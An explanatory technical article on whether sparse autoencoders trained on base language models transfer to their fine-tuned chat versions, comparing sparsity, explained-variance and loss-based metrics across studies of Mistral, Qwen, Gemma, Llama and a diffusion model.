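# Transferring sparse dictionaries between base and fine-tuned language models

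## What is a sparse dictionary, and what does it mean for one to transfer?

A sparse autoencoder, or dictionary for short, is a small neural network that researchers train to study a larger one. It takes a vector of numbers that a language model has computed while processing text and approximates it as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each direction corresponds to something a person can name, such as a topic or a grammatical role. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) used this method to extract many interpretable features from a one-layer language model, and researchers have since trained dictionaries on models as large as GPT-4.

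Each dictionary is trained on the internal vectors of a single model. Language models, however, come in families. A developer trains a base model on a large body of general text, and then the developer or someone else fine-tunes it into a chat assistant, a model specialized for medicine or coding, or a model that reasons at length before answering. Transfer means taking a dictionary trained on one model in a family and applying it, unchanged, to another.

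Transferring dictionaries is useful in practice because training them takes a lot of compute. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a release of more than 400 dictionaries for Google's Gemma 2 models, reports using over 20% of the compute that went into training GPT-3. Models often have many fine-tuned versions, and anyone can make another if the weights are public. Gemma Scope covers every layer of two base models but only three layers of one chat model, so a researcher who wants to study the chat model at any other layer must either reuse a base dictionary or train a new one. Transfer is also of scientific interest, because whether a base model's dictionary works on the chat model may show how much fine-tuning changes inside a model.

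### Activations, the residual stream and fine-tuning

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. The vectors it computes along the way are its activations. Most transfer experiments use activations from the residual stream, the vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes this vector as the sum of the token's original embedding and the outputs of all the layers so far. It has a few hundred dimensions in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. Later layers get all their information about the text from these vectors.

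The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no special status. As Elhage and colleagues point out, one could rotate the whole space and adjust every matrix that touches it, leaving the model's behaviour unchanged. Dictionary features are therefore directions in the space rather than individual coordinates. For the same reason, trying to transfer a dictionary makes sense only between models from the same pretraining run. Two models trained from different random starting points need not use similar directions, even if they behave alike, whereas a fine-tuned model starts with the base model's weights and therefore its directions.

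Fine-tuning continues training a base model on a smaller, more carefully chosen dataset. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to predict good responses to prompts, token by token. In preference-based fine-tuning, people or another model compare candidate answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. Developers of chat models commonly use both, one after the other. Full fine-tuning updates all the weights, while partial fine-tuning trains only a small share of them or a few small added matrices. Fine-tuning usually doesn't change the number of entries in the residual stream vector, so a dictionary trained on the base model can take the chat model's activations as input without modification, but the quality of its output has to be tested.

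### Inside a dictionary

Call the activation vector $x$. A dictionary has an encoder, which turns $x$ into a list of latent activations $f(x)$, and a decoder, which turns that list back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f(x) = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W$ and the offset vectors $b$. The function $\sigma$ sets most entries of the list to zero; in the simplest version it is the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The list is much longer than the activation vector. *Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024), a set of dictionaries for Llama-3.1-8B, uses lists 8 and 32 times as long, or about 32,000 and 128,000 entries.

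Written out as a sum, the decoder is easier to grasp:

$$\hat{x} = b_{\text{dec}} + f_1(x)\,d_1 + f_2(x)\,d_2 + \dots + f_M(x)\,d_M$$

Here $d_i$ is the $i$-th column of $W_{\text{dec}}$, a fixed direction in the residual stream, and $f_i(x)$ is how much of that direction is present at the current token. A latent is one such unit, together with its encoder row and decoder column. The word "feature" is best kept for a concept that the model is thought to represent, which a latent may not capture.

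Training minimises a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i(x)|$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second penalises latent activity, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, the dictionary could reconstruct every vector well by spreading it over thousands of latents, but this would explain nothing. Newer designs control sparsity more directly. A TopK dictionary keeps the $k$ largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) trained dictionaries of this kind on GPT-4. A JumpReLU dictionary, the kind in Gemma Scope, gives each latent its own learned threshold and zeroes any activation below it.

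Either the encoder or the decoder can fail to transfer. Fine-tuning might introduce a direction that no column of the decoder matches. Or the directions might survive while the encoder, with its old weights and thresholds, fires on the wrong tokens or with the wrong strength. Both halves might also keep working while only the model's use of its features changes. This is the feature drift hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning changes when existing features activate but not which features exist.

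### Two dictionaries, two models and a choice of text

The basic experiment crosses two dictionaries with two models.

| | Activations of the base model | Activations of the chat model |
|---|---|---|
| Base dictionary | native | transferred |
| Chat dictionary | transferred | native |

A native dictionary is one tested on the model it was made for, and it serves as the standard of comparison. To judge a base dictionary on the chat model, one measures how much worse it does than the chat dictionary on that model. Comparing the base dictionary's results on the chat and base models is less informative, because the difference depends on both the quality of the dictionary and how hard each model's activations are to reconstruct. Several studies have no chat dictionary and can make only this second comparison.

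The table leaves out a third variable, the text that the model processes to produce activations. This text can be web pages, users' prompts, or rollouts, which the model generates itself in answer to a prompt. Researchers need text both to train the dictionary and to test it, so He et al. distinguish the language model, the dictionary's training data and the downstream task. For example, splicing their base dictionaries into the chat model did less harm than splicing them into the base model, but the chat model was processing chat histories, and they suggest that such tasks may tolerate errors better.

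Suppose a base dictionary trained on web pages does worse on a chat model's conversations than a chat dictionary trained on conversations. The reason may be that the model's weights changed in a way the base dictionary can't capture, or just that the base dictionary wasn't trained on conversations. A difference in training text can produce a sizeable gap even when the language model hasn't been fine-tuned. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) compared dictionaries trained on domain-specific text with the general-purpose ones from Gemma Scope, on the same Gemma 2 models, and the specialised dictionaries explained roughly 15 to 20% more of the variance.

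The two Gemma Scope releases train their chat dictionaries differently. In the first, Lieberum and colleagues used the same pretraining documents as for the base dictionaries, adding only the markers that open a user's turn and the model's turn. That keeps the text nearly constant, so a difference between the dictionaries mostly reflects the models. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) started each chat dictionary from the finished base dictionary and trained it further on rollouts. This may well produce better dictionaries for studying chat, but differences between the base and chat dictionaries then reflect both the model's new weights and the new text, and the shared starting point will tend to make the two dictionaries look alike.

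### Measuring sparsity and reconstruction

There is no agreed measure of a dictionary's quality, as McDougall and colleagues acknowledge. Transfer studies use a few standard metrics, each with a weakness that affects what a good score means.

L0 is the average number of latents active on a token, $\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x)\|_0$, where $\|\cdot\|_0$ counts the non-zero entries and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over tokens. It should be reported alongside every other score, because using more latents makes accurate reconstruction easier. A transferred dictionary might match the native one's reconstruction only by using twice as many latents. This can't happen with a strict TopK dictionary, because $k$ fixes the count, so any mismatch appears as reconstruction error instead.

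The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the reconstruction error with the error of a trivial guess, namely the average activation $\bar{x}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|x - \bar{x}\|^2} \qquad\qquad \text{explained variance} = 1 - \text{FVU}$$

An FVU of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and an FVU of 1 means the dictionary does no better than always predicting the average activation. A badly mismatched dictionary can have an FVU above 1, which makes its explained variance negative.

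Some papers use "explained variance" for a different quantity. He and colleagues divide the error by $\|x\|^2$, without subtracting the mean. So does *DLM-Scope* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), which applies base dictionaries to a fine-tuned diffusion language model, a type that generates text by filling in masked tokens over several steps. Gemma Scope and *Aligned Training* (2026), a paper on dictionary training, subtract the mean. As an invented example, suppose the average squared distance of a chat model's activations from their mean is 100 and the squared length of the mean is 300, so the average squared length of an activation is 400. A dictionary with a squared error of 35 then scores 65% if the mean is subtracted and 91% if it is not. A "dictionary" that always returned the mean would score 0% and 75%, respectively. Figures from papers that use different formulas are therefore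 not comparable, and even within one paper, scores computed without subtracting the mean understate the difference between two dictionaries.

Even after the mean is subtracted, a few outlier activations can distort the score. These are vectors many times longer than the average, and they occur mostly at the first token and a few special positions. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, examined ten models and found that these outliers put between 70 and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers along a single direction. A dictionary can therefore get an excellent score by reconstructing that direction alone. Their dictionaries for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the variance overall but missed 33% of the variance in all the other directions. Leaving out the first token reduced the dominant direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share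 stayed at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B. So a transferred and a native dictionary can both explain more than 99% of the variance and still differ widely in how they reconstruct ordinary content. A few badly reconstructed outliers can also give a terrible average score to a dictionary that works on nearly every token.

### Measuring the effect on the model's predictions

Reconstruction scores treat all errors of the same size alike, though the model may depend heavily on one direction and hardly at all on another. The second family of measures therefore tests how the reconstruction affects the model's predictions. The experimenter runs the model up to the chosen layer, replaces the activation with $\hat{x}$, runs the remaining layers as usual, and measures the cross-entropy of the next-token predictions, called the spliced loss. Subtracting the model's ordinary loss gives what is often called delta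 loss, the main measure in Gemma Scope.

For a chat model, it also matters which tokens the loss is measured on. Chat fine-tuning usually trains the model to predict its own responses but not the user's messages, so a change in loss on those messages is hard to interpret.

Many papers convert the spliced loss into a percentage, loss recovered. The protocol in *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) has three runs over the same text: one with the model untouched, one with the activation replaced by zeros (zero-ablation), and one with the reconstruction in its place. The score is then

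$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}} - \text{loss}_{\text{spliced}}}{\text{loss}_{\text{zero}} - \text{loss}_{\text{clean}}}$$

A dictionary that always outputs zero scores 0%, and one that reconstructs its input perfectly scores 100%, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) explains.

The invented chat model can also show how the measures can give different results. Its clean loss is 2.0, and its loss under zero-ablation is 12.0. The native dictionary is the one with a squared error of 35, and a base dictionary transferred to the same model has a squared error of 50.

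| | Explained variance | Spliced loss | Increase over clean loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native dictionary | 65% | 2.3 | 0.3 | 97% |
| Transferred dictionary | 50% | 2.6 | 0.6 | 94% |

The transferred dictionary fails to explain half of the variance and degrades the model's predictions twice as much as the native one does. Its loss recovered is only three points lower, so a reader who looked only at the last column would conclude that it was almost as good as the native dictionary.

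Loss recovered scores run high because the baseline replaces the residual stream vector with zeros. This wipes out everything the earlier layers have computed at that position, and the model's predictions collapse, so nearly any reconstruction is a large improvement. Gao and colleagues spliced a dictionary of 16 million latents into GPT-4 and recovered 98.2% of the loss, but the model then predicted only as well as one trained with 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute. They proposed reporting this compute equivalent instead. Arthur Conmy, a co-author of Gemma Scope, replied in an online discussion that this measure takes a great deal of computation, since it requires facts about smaller language models. He said the zero baseline had stayed in use mostly for continuity with earlier work and because it is easier to explain than a baseline built on the mean.

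Later results confirm that the percentage of loss recovered barely distinguishes better dictionaries from worse ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), cutting the training data tenfold, from 50 million to 5 million randomly selected examples, lowered loss recovered only from 97.7% to 97.2% in one set of runs. Those dictionaries activate around 2,000 latents per token, far more than usual, which makes high scores easier to reach, but sparse dictionaries also commonly score in the high nineties. The increase in loss is therefore a better measure of transfer, when compared with the native dictionary's increase on the same model and text.

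Dictionaries with equal losses can still differ in other ways. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared fully trained dictionaries with ones that had some parts frozen at random values. The frozen versions matched the trained ones on cross-entropy, although explained variance was 0.81 for a trained dictionary and as low as 0.27 for one with a frozen random decoder. In *SAEBench*, a benchmark of more than 200 dictionaries, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) found that better reconstruction at a given sparsity did not reliably improve performance on practical tasks. They regard the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction as "necessary but not sufficient" for evaluation. A transferred dictionary could therefore match the native one on every measure defined here even if some of its latents no longer meant what their labels say. Checking for this requires examining the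 latents themselves.

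## Does a base dictionary reconstruct a chat model, and the reverse?

Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda published the first systematic test of transfer between base and chat models in July 2024, as an interim report. Later studies have covered more models, more layers and newer dictionary designs, but their report is still the best place to start because they trained a native dictionary for every model and tested transfer in both directions.

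Kissane and colleagues studied Mistral-7B and Qwen1.5-0.5B, each paired with its chat version. A third pair, Gemma 1 2B, failed outright and needs separate discussion. For each base and chat model, they trained one dictionary on the residual stream at a middle layer (layer 16 in Mistral and layer 13 of 24 in Qwen). The Mistral dictionaries have about 131,000 latents and the Qwen dictionaries have 32,768. All were trained on the Pile, a large public collection of web pages, books, papers and code. Because the base and chat dictionaries had the same training text, differences between them should come mostly from the models, although some could be due to chance, since each model had only one dictionary.

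The main test used 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, without chat formatting. Kissane and colleagues excluded outlier activations, which they defined as vectors longer than a threshold set for each model family. This removed less than 0.25% of each model's activations, but the transferred dictionaries reconstruct those vectors very badly. The results therefore apply only to ordinary tokens.

### Mistral-7B

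| Dictionary | Model | L0 | Explained variance | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (native) | Chat | 101 | 69.2% | 1.70 | 1.78 | 99.01% |
| Base (transferred) | Chat | 126 | 60.9% | 1.70 | 1.80 | 98.85% |
| Base (native) | Base | 95 | 68.1% | 1.51 | 1.63 | 98.71% |
| Chat (transferred) | Base | 72 | 52.6% | 1.51 | 1.79 | 96.82% |

The loss recovered in the second row follows from the two losses in that row and the loss under zero-ablation, which was 10.37:

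$$\frac{10.37 - 1.80}{10.37 - 1.70} = \frac{8.57}{8.67} \approx 98.85\%$$

Replacing the activations with zeros raises the chat model's loss by 8.67. Replacing them with the base dictionary's reconstruction raises it by only 0.10, compared with 0.08 for the native dictionary. Taking $e^{-\text{loss}}$ converts a loss into a typical probability for the correct next token, which is about 18.3% for the untouched chat model, 16.9% with the native dictionary, and 16.5% with the base dictionary. Most of the drop therefore comes from using any dictionary at all rather than from using the base model's.

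The base dictionary does less well on explained variance. It fails to explain 39.1% of the variance in the chat model's activations, compared with 30.8% for the chat model's own dictionary. It is also less sparse, using a quarter more latents per token.

Transfer from chat to base worked less well. The chat dictionary leaves 47.4% of the variance in the base model's activations unexplained, compared with 31.9% for the base model's own dictionary. It also raises the loss by 0.28 instead of 0.12, more than twice as much, although the difference on the percentage scale is less than two points (96.82% compared with 98.71%).

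Part of this asymmetry may come from how many latents the dictionaries activate (their L0). Both Mistral dictionaries activate more latents on the chat model than on the base model (126 against 95 for the base dictionary, and 101 against 72 for the chat dictionary). On the base model, the chat dictionary therefore uses fewer latents than the base dictionary, which alone would make its reconstructions worse. One possible cause of the difference between models is the length of the activations, since a longer vector pushes more latents past a fixed threshold. Lieberum and colleagues rescaled the activations of the Gemma 2 9B chat model to the base model's average length before applying base dictionaries. Fewer latents fired, but the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction became very slightly worse. So L0 can differ between two models even when the dictionary's directions suit both equally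 well.

### Qwen1.5-0.5B

| Dictionary | Model | L0 | Explained variance | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat (native) | Chat | 27 | 76.1% | 2.99 | 3.42 | 95.75% |
| Base (transferred) | Chat | 18 | 59.2% | 2.99 | 3.23 | 97.64% |
| Base (native) | Base | 22 | 74.4% | 2.29 | 2.65 | 96.58% |
| Chat (transferred) | Base | 44 | 69.9% | 2.29 | 2.67 | 96.47% |

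On the chat model, the base dictionary recovers more of the loss than the native one (97.64% against 95.75%) and raises the loss by less (0.24 against 0.43). But it explains 17 percentage points less of the variance and uses a third fewer latents. Someone could therefore conclude that the base dictionary is the better tool for studying the chat model or that it transferred poorly, depending on whether they looked only at the loss or only at the variance.

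On the base model, the chat dictionary harms predictions almost no more than the native dictionary does, and it explains only 4.5 points less variance. But it uses 44 latents per token, twice as many as the native dictionary, so these similar scores overstate how well it transfers.

### Results on instructions and answers

The Pile contains little text like the answers chat models are meant to give, so Kissane and colleagues ran a second test on about 50 instructions from Alpaca, a public instruction dataset. The chat model answered each instruction, and they applied the same Pile-trained dictionaries separately to the prompt tokens and the answer tokens, again excluding outliers.

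| Chat model and text | Dictionary | L0 | Explained variance | Clean loss | Spliced loss | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, rollouts | Native | 168 | 54.4% | 0.16 | 0.46 | 97.67% |
| Mistral, rollouts | Base | 190 | 49.7% | 0.16 | 0.49 | 97.42% |
| Mistral, user prompts | Native | 95 | 62.6% | 3.25 | 3.17 | 100.9% |
| Mistral, user prompts | Base | 147 | 52.3% | 3.25 | 3.25 | 99.95% |
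| Qwen, rollouts | Native | 43 | 66.6% | 0.62 | 1.20 | 95.87% |
| Qwen, rollouts | Base | 30 | 57.0% | 0.62 | 1.31 | 95.13% |
| Qwen, user prompts | Native | 31 | 67.1% | 4.20 | 6.55 | 78.3% |
| Qwen, user prompts | Base | 58 | 55.3% | 4.20 | 3.69 | 104% |

On rollouts, the base dictionaries came close to the native ones, but neither kind did well. Mistral's clean loss is tiny on rollouts because the model is predicting text it generated itself by always choosing the most likely token. It typically gives the next token a probability of 85%, which falls to 63% with the native dictionary and 61% with the base dictionary. A dictionary can therefore score above 97% loss recovered and still cause a large drop in the probability the model gives to its own tokens.

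Both dictionaries also explained much less of the variance on Mistral's rollouts than on the Pile, likely because of the text they were trained on. In a follow-up on the same layer of the Qwen chat model, *SAEs are highly dataset dependent* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda trained one dictionary on the Pile and another on LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. Each explained about 81% of the variance on the kind of text it was trained on and about 75% on the other kind. A native dictionary trained without conversations is therefore a lenient standard for judging transfer to conversations.

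The results were strangest on user prompts, where the base dictionary lowered Qwen's loss from 4.20 to 3.69, so the chat model predicted the prompts better than it did unmodified. The native dictionary raised the loss to 6.55, although it explained 12 percentage points more of the variance. Kissane and colleagues cautioned that losses on user prompts are hard to interpret. Fifty instructions also contain few tokens, so a handful of very bad predictions could account for much of the native dictionary's loss.

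### Why the loss and the variance disagree

Lieberum and colleagues found a milder form of the same disagreement between loss and unexplained variance on Gemma 2 9B. They compared base and chat dictionaries on 1,024 rollouts from the chat model. Both increased the loss only a little, the base dictionaries slightly more, but the gap in unexplained variance was wider. They speculated that fine-tuning mostly reweights old features and adds some new, chat-specific ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. A base dictionary would miss the new features, which would raise its unexplained variance but barely affect the loss.

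That could explain how a transferred dictionary nearly matches the native one on loss despite capturing less variance. It doesn't explain how a transferred dictionary could do better than the native one, as it did for Qwen on the Pile, or how splicing it in could improve on the untouched model. Lieberum and colleagues also saw improvements over the untouched model in some runs on user prompts. They pointed out that fine-tuning gives a chat model no incentive to predict what users write. This explains why the model's predictions on user prompts have room to improve, but not why a base dictionary would improve them.

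A possible reading, which neither group proposed, is that the base dictionary pulls the chat model's activations back towards those of the base model. The dictionary can only produce combinations of directions that it learned from the base model, in amounts set by an encoder that it also learned there. Where fine-tuning has shifted an activation in a way that the dictionary doesn't capture, the reconstruction will lose part of the shift. Let $x_b$ and $x_c$ be the activations of the base and chat models on the same token. The reconstruction would then look roughly like

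$$\hat{x} = x_c + \alpha\,(x_b - x_c) + \varepsilon$$

where $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the pull and $\varepsilon$ is ordinary reconstruction error. The error normally raises the loss. The pull should lower it on text that the base model predicts better, and the loss would then flatter the transferred dictionary.

There is good evidence that base models predict most text better than chat models. *Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) compared chat versions of Llama 2 and OLMo, all tuned on human preferences, with their base models on nine collections of text. The chat models predicted every kind of text worse, including conversations with assistants, and were better only at predicting their own output. The clean losses that Kissane and colleagues measured on the Pile were also higher for the chat models, by 0.19 for Mistral (1.70 against 1.51) and 0.70 for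 Qwen (2.99 against 2.29).

The sizes of these gaps fit this interpretation. A pull towards the base model can lower the loss only slightly in Mistral but by much more in Qwen, where the base dictionary did better. On the Qwen base model, the base dictionary raises the loss by 0.36. If its ordinary error raised the chat model's loss by the same amount, the pull would have to lower the loss by 0.12, or about a sixth of the gap, to produce the observed increase of 0.24. Applying the same fraction to Mistral predicts an increase of 0.09, compared with the observed 0.10. With only two models and one adjustable fraction, this shows only that the sizes are plausible.

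Rollouts are a better check because the chat model predicts them better than the base model does, so a pull towards the base model should raise the loss. In Qwen, the base dictionary's advantage disappears on rollouts, where it raises the loss by 0.69, compared with 0.58 for the native dictionary. The reading also implies that a chat dictionary should hurt a base model more than its reconstruction error would suggest. In Qwen, the chat dictionary leaves 30% of the base model's variance unexplained and raises its loss by 0.38. The base dictionary leaves more of the chat model's variance unexplained, 41%, but raises its loss by only 0.24.

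Other results count against this reading, or at least against relying on it alone. On Mistral's user prompts, the native dictionary lowered the loss by 0.08 and the base dictionary left it unchanged, although a pull towards the base model's activations should have favoured the base dictionary. The native dictionary was not trained on those activations, so it had no obvious way to pull towards them.

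A dictionary can lower the loss even on the model it was trained on. In *ScopeSAE*, Zeng, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained a dictionary on activations from several layers of a chat model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, using for each token the layer that most influenced the prediction. Replacing the activations with the dictionary's reconstructions lowered the loss on web text by 0.20. They believed they were the first to report such an effect, but the user-prompt runs of 2024 already contained examples. They attribute the lower loss to the dictionary removing parts of the activation that are irrelevant to the correct prediction and interfere with it.

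Zeng and colleagues also measured the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the model's predictions before and after splicing, which is zero if the predictions are identical. It was 495 for their dictionary and 109 for an ordinary one that raised the loss by 0.10. When they retrained the decoder to keep the predictions close to the original model's, the divergence fell to 98 and the loss rose to 0.07 above its clean level. So the dictionary with the lower loss reproduced the model's predictions less faithfully. The same may well be true of the base dictionary on Qwen's user prompts, whatever the mechanism.

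The native dictionary for the Qwen chat model may also have been weak. The Pile dictionary that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda trained for their follow-up raised the loss by 0.28, compared with 0.43 for the original. Against the new dictionary, the base dictionary's lead would shrink from 0.19 to 0.04. The comparison is loose, because the new dictionary used 63 latents per token instead of 27 and they wrapped the text in chat formatting. Still, it suggests that one poor dictionary explains much of the odd result.

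Such a dictionary is easy to produce by accident, since the usual training loss doesn't measure the effect on the model's predictions. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, added a KL divergence penalty for the last 25 million tokens of training, which cut the increase in the model's loss by 20 to 50%. Several other quick fixes gave similar gains, and combining them gave no further improvement, which suggests that they all correct the same error. Explained variance and preserved loss can also rank dictionaries differently without any transfer. On the small model Pythia-1.4B, the dictionaries in *ReSAE* (2026) explained less variance than standard ones at every level of sparsity, yet preserved the model's loss better when each layer's reconstruction started from the clean activation.

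A later measurement limits how strong the pull could be. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, studied six other pairs of base and chat models, including Qwen2.5 models. They selected tokens on which the two models' activations differed substantially (a cosine similarity below 0.9) and calculated

$$\frac{\|x_c - \hat{x}\|^2}{\|x_c - x_b\|^2}$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the base dictionary's reconstruction of the chat activation. A dictionary that simply returned the base model's activation would score 1. The actual ratios ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, so the reconstructions stayed closer to the chat model's activations than the base model's activations were. This rules out a complete pull, but not a strong one. If the whole error lay along the line from $x_c$ to $x_b$, the ratio would equal $\alpha^2$, and $\alpha$ would be between 0.55 and 0.84.

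A direct test would compare the spliced chat model's predictions with those of the unmodified base and chat models. If the base dictionary pulls activations back towards those of the base model, the predictions should move towards the base model's too. If it only removes distracting components, there is no particular reason to expect that shift.

### How far transfer holds in each direction

Dividing each transferred dictionary's figures by those of the native dictionary puts the results on a common scale. A value of 1 means the two were equal, and higher values mean the transferred dictionary left more variance unexplained, harmed the predictions more or used more latents. The user prompts are omitted because some of their loss increases are zero or negative, which makes the ratio meaningless.

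| Transfer | Text | Unexplained variance | Increase in loss | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, base to chat | Pile | 1.27 | 1.25 | 1.25 |
| Mistral, base to chat | Rollouts | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.13 |
| Mistral, chat to base | Pile | 1.49 | 2.33 | 0.76 |
| Qwen, base to chat | Pile | 1.71 | 0.56 | 0.67 |
| Qwen, base to chat | Rollouts | 1.29 | 1.19 | 0.70 |
| Qwen, chat to base | Pile | 1.18 | 1.06 | 2.00 |

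For Mistral's base dictionary on the chat model, the two metrics give almost the same result once converted to error. The drops in explained variance and loss recovered both correspond to about a quarter more error on the Pile and a tenth more on rollouts. Much of the apparent conflict came from the compressed scale of loss recovered, which made its drop look trivial while the drop in explained variance looked serious. The remaining conflict is concentrated in Qwen on the Pile and in the user prompts, text that the chat models predict poorly.

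In every case, the transferred dictionary leaves 10 to 71% more variance unexplained than the native one. Transfer looks nearly perfect by loss recovered, where the two dictionaries are within two points of each other except on the user prompts. Results for the increase in loss are mixed, but on the Pile they always favour transfer from base to chat. The ratio of the transferred dictionary's increase to the native one's is 1.25 in that direction and 2.33 in the other for Mistral, and 0.56 and 1.06 for Qwen. A pull towards the model that predicts the text better would produce this pattern, so the advantage may overstate how well base dictionaries describe chat models.

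Measured by explained variance, base-to-chat transfer works better in Mistral and chat-to-base transfer works better in Qwen. In both families, the transferred dictionary that did better used more latents than the native one, and the one that did worse used fewer. Sparsity could therefore explain the whole difference. To settle the question, researchers would have to train several dictionaries per model at different sparsity levels and compare them at equal L0, as Lieberum and colleagues did from base to chat on Gemma 2 9B.

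## Does transfer hold across model families, layers and kinds of text?

Kissane and colleagues tested two pairs of models at one middle layer each, with dictionaries that activated different numbers of latents. Five later tests together cover Gemma 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and a diffusion language model, at depths from the first layer to the last. Their results are hard to combine because the tests use different text and only three include a dictionary trained on the chat model itself.

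| Chat model | Layers | Test text | Native chat dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 9, 20 and 31 of 42 | Rollouts and user prompts | Yes, trained on pretraining documents |
| Gemma 2 2B | Not stated | Web pages | No |
| Llama-3.1-8B | All 32 | Conversations | No |
| Six models from Gemma 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 | Three per model, down to about 75% of the depth | Conversations | Yes, trained on conversations |
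| Dream-7B (diffusion) | Six, from near the input to the output | General text and rollouts | Yes, trained on general text |

The base dictionary worked on the chat model in all five tests, except in one case at the very end of the network. The tests differ on how much accuracy it loses and whether the model or the text causes the loss.

### Base and chat dictionaries at equal sparsity

Lieberum and colleagues came closest to changing only the model, because they trained their base and chat dictionaries for Gemma 2 9B on nearly the same text. They trained the chat dictionaries at three layers, in two sizes (about 16,000 and 131,000 latents) and at several levels of sparsity, with as many training tokens as the base dictionaries of the same size. They generated rollouts from prompts in the instruction data used for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, sampling each token in proportion to the model's probabilities,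 whereas Kissane and colleagues always took the most likely token.

The base dictionaries nearly matched the chat dictionaries on loss but not on variance. Lieberum and colleagues plotted both measures against L0, so this holds at equal sparsity. The gap in variance is therefore not just a side effect of one dictionary using fewer latents, a possibility that the Mistral and Qwen results left open. Training text can't explain much of the gap either. On this model, at least, fine-tuning changed the activations in ways that the base dictionary only partly captures.

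They had no chat dictionaries for the smaller Gemma 2 2B. They measured how well the base dictionaries reconstructed the chat model's activations on user prompts at layers 4, 12 and 21, and judged that the base dictionaries transferred well. But without a chat dictionary to compare against, it is hard to say how much accuracy was lost.

In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) wanted to remove hazardous biology knowledge from the chat version of the same small model, but only the base version had public dictionaries. To check that a base dictionary would work on the chat model, they spliced it into both models and measured the loss on 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. The dictionary raised the base model's loss by 0.863 and the chat model's by 0.886, a difference of less than 3%.

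The text and the dictionary were the same in both runs, so the small difference comes only from the models' weights. But the dictionary made both models' predictions much worse. A loss increase of 0.86 cuts the typical probability of the correct next token by 58%, whereas the native dictionary for the Mistral base model cut it by 11%. When a dictionary degrades its own model this much, a small extra loss on another model is weak evidence that a more accurate dictionary would transfer equally well.

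The experiment gives better evidence. Farrell and colleagues picked 10 to 50 biology-related latents from a base dictionary at layer 3 and set each one to a large negative value whenever it fired in the chat model. The model then got many biology questions wrong that it had previously answered correctly. Adding the directions of randomly chosen latents at the same triggers was much less effective, so the base dictionary's directions had specific effects in the chat model. However, random directions worked just as well on an older Gemma chat model with a native dictionary, so this check doesn't reliably separate good dictionaries from bad ones.

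### How much comes from the text and how much from the weights

Applying a base model's dictionary to a chat model in conversation changes both the weights and the kind of text. Galichin and colleagues measured the effects of these two changes separately in Gemma 2 (2B and 9B), Llama 3 (3B and 8B) and Qwen2.5 (3B and 7B), covering more models than earlier studies.

For each model, they trained base dictionaries at three depths on 2 billion tokens of SlimPajama, a cleaned collection of web pages, books and code. The dictionaries have 65,536 latents and use a TopK design with 100 active per token, so sparsity can't differ between settings. They then measured the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) in three settings:

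1. the base model reading SlimPajama;
2. the base model reading conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M;
3. the chat model reading those conversations.

Changing only the text, from the first setting to the second, raised FVU by about 5%. Changing only the weights, from the second setting to the third, added another 2 to 3%. The base dictionaries did about 9% worse than native dictionaries trained on the chat models and conversations.

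The paper does not specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes. To show why this matters, the table starts from an invented example in which a base dictionary leaves 20% of the variance unexplained in the first setting. The other values follow from the reported changes.

| Dictionary and setting | FVU if the changes are in points | FVU if the changes are relative |
|---|---|---|
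| Base dictionary, base model, SlimPajama | 20% | 20% |
| Base dictionary, base model, conversations | 25% | 21% |
| Base dictionary, chat model, conversations | 27.5% | 21.5% |
| Chat dictionary, chat model, conversations | 18.5% | 19.7% |

The transferred dictionary leaves about 50% more variance unexplained than the native one if the changes are in percentage points, but only 9% more if they are relative.

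The 5% increase in FVU probably means five percentage points rather than a relative increase. The FVU values that Galichin and colleagues plot stay below 0.35, so a relative increase of 5% would be less than two points, and the contrast they describe between Qwen2.5 and the other families would be hard to see. Five points is also close to an earlier result. The dictionaries that Kissane, Krzyzanowski and Nanda trained on a Qwen1.5 chat model lost about six points of explained variance on unfamiliar text, while their FVU rose by about a third in relative terms.

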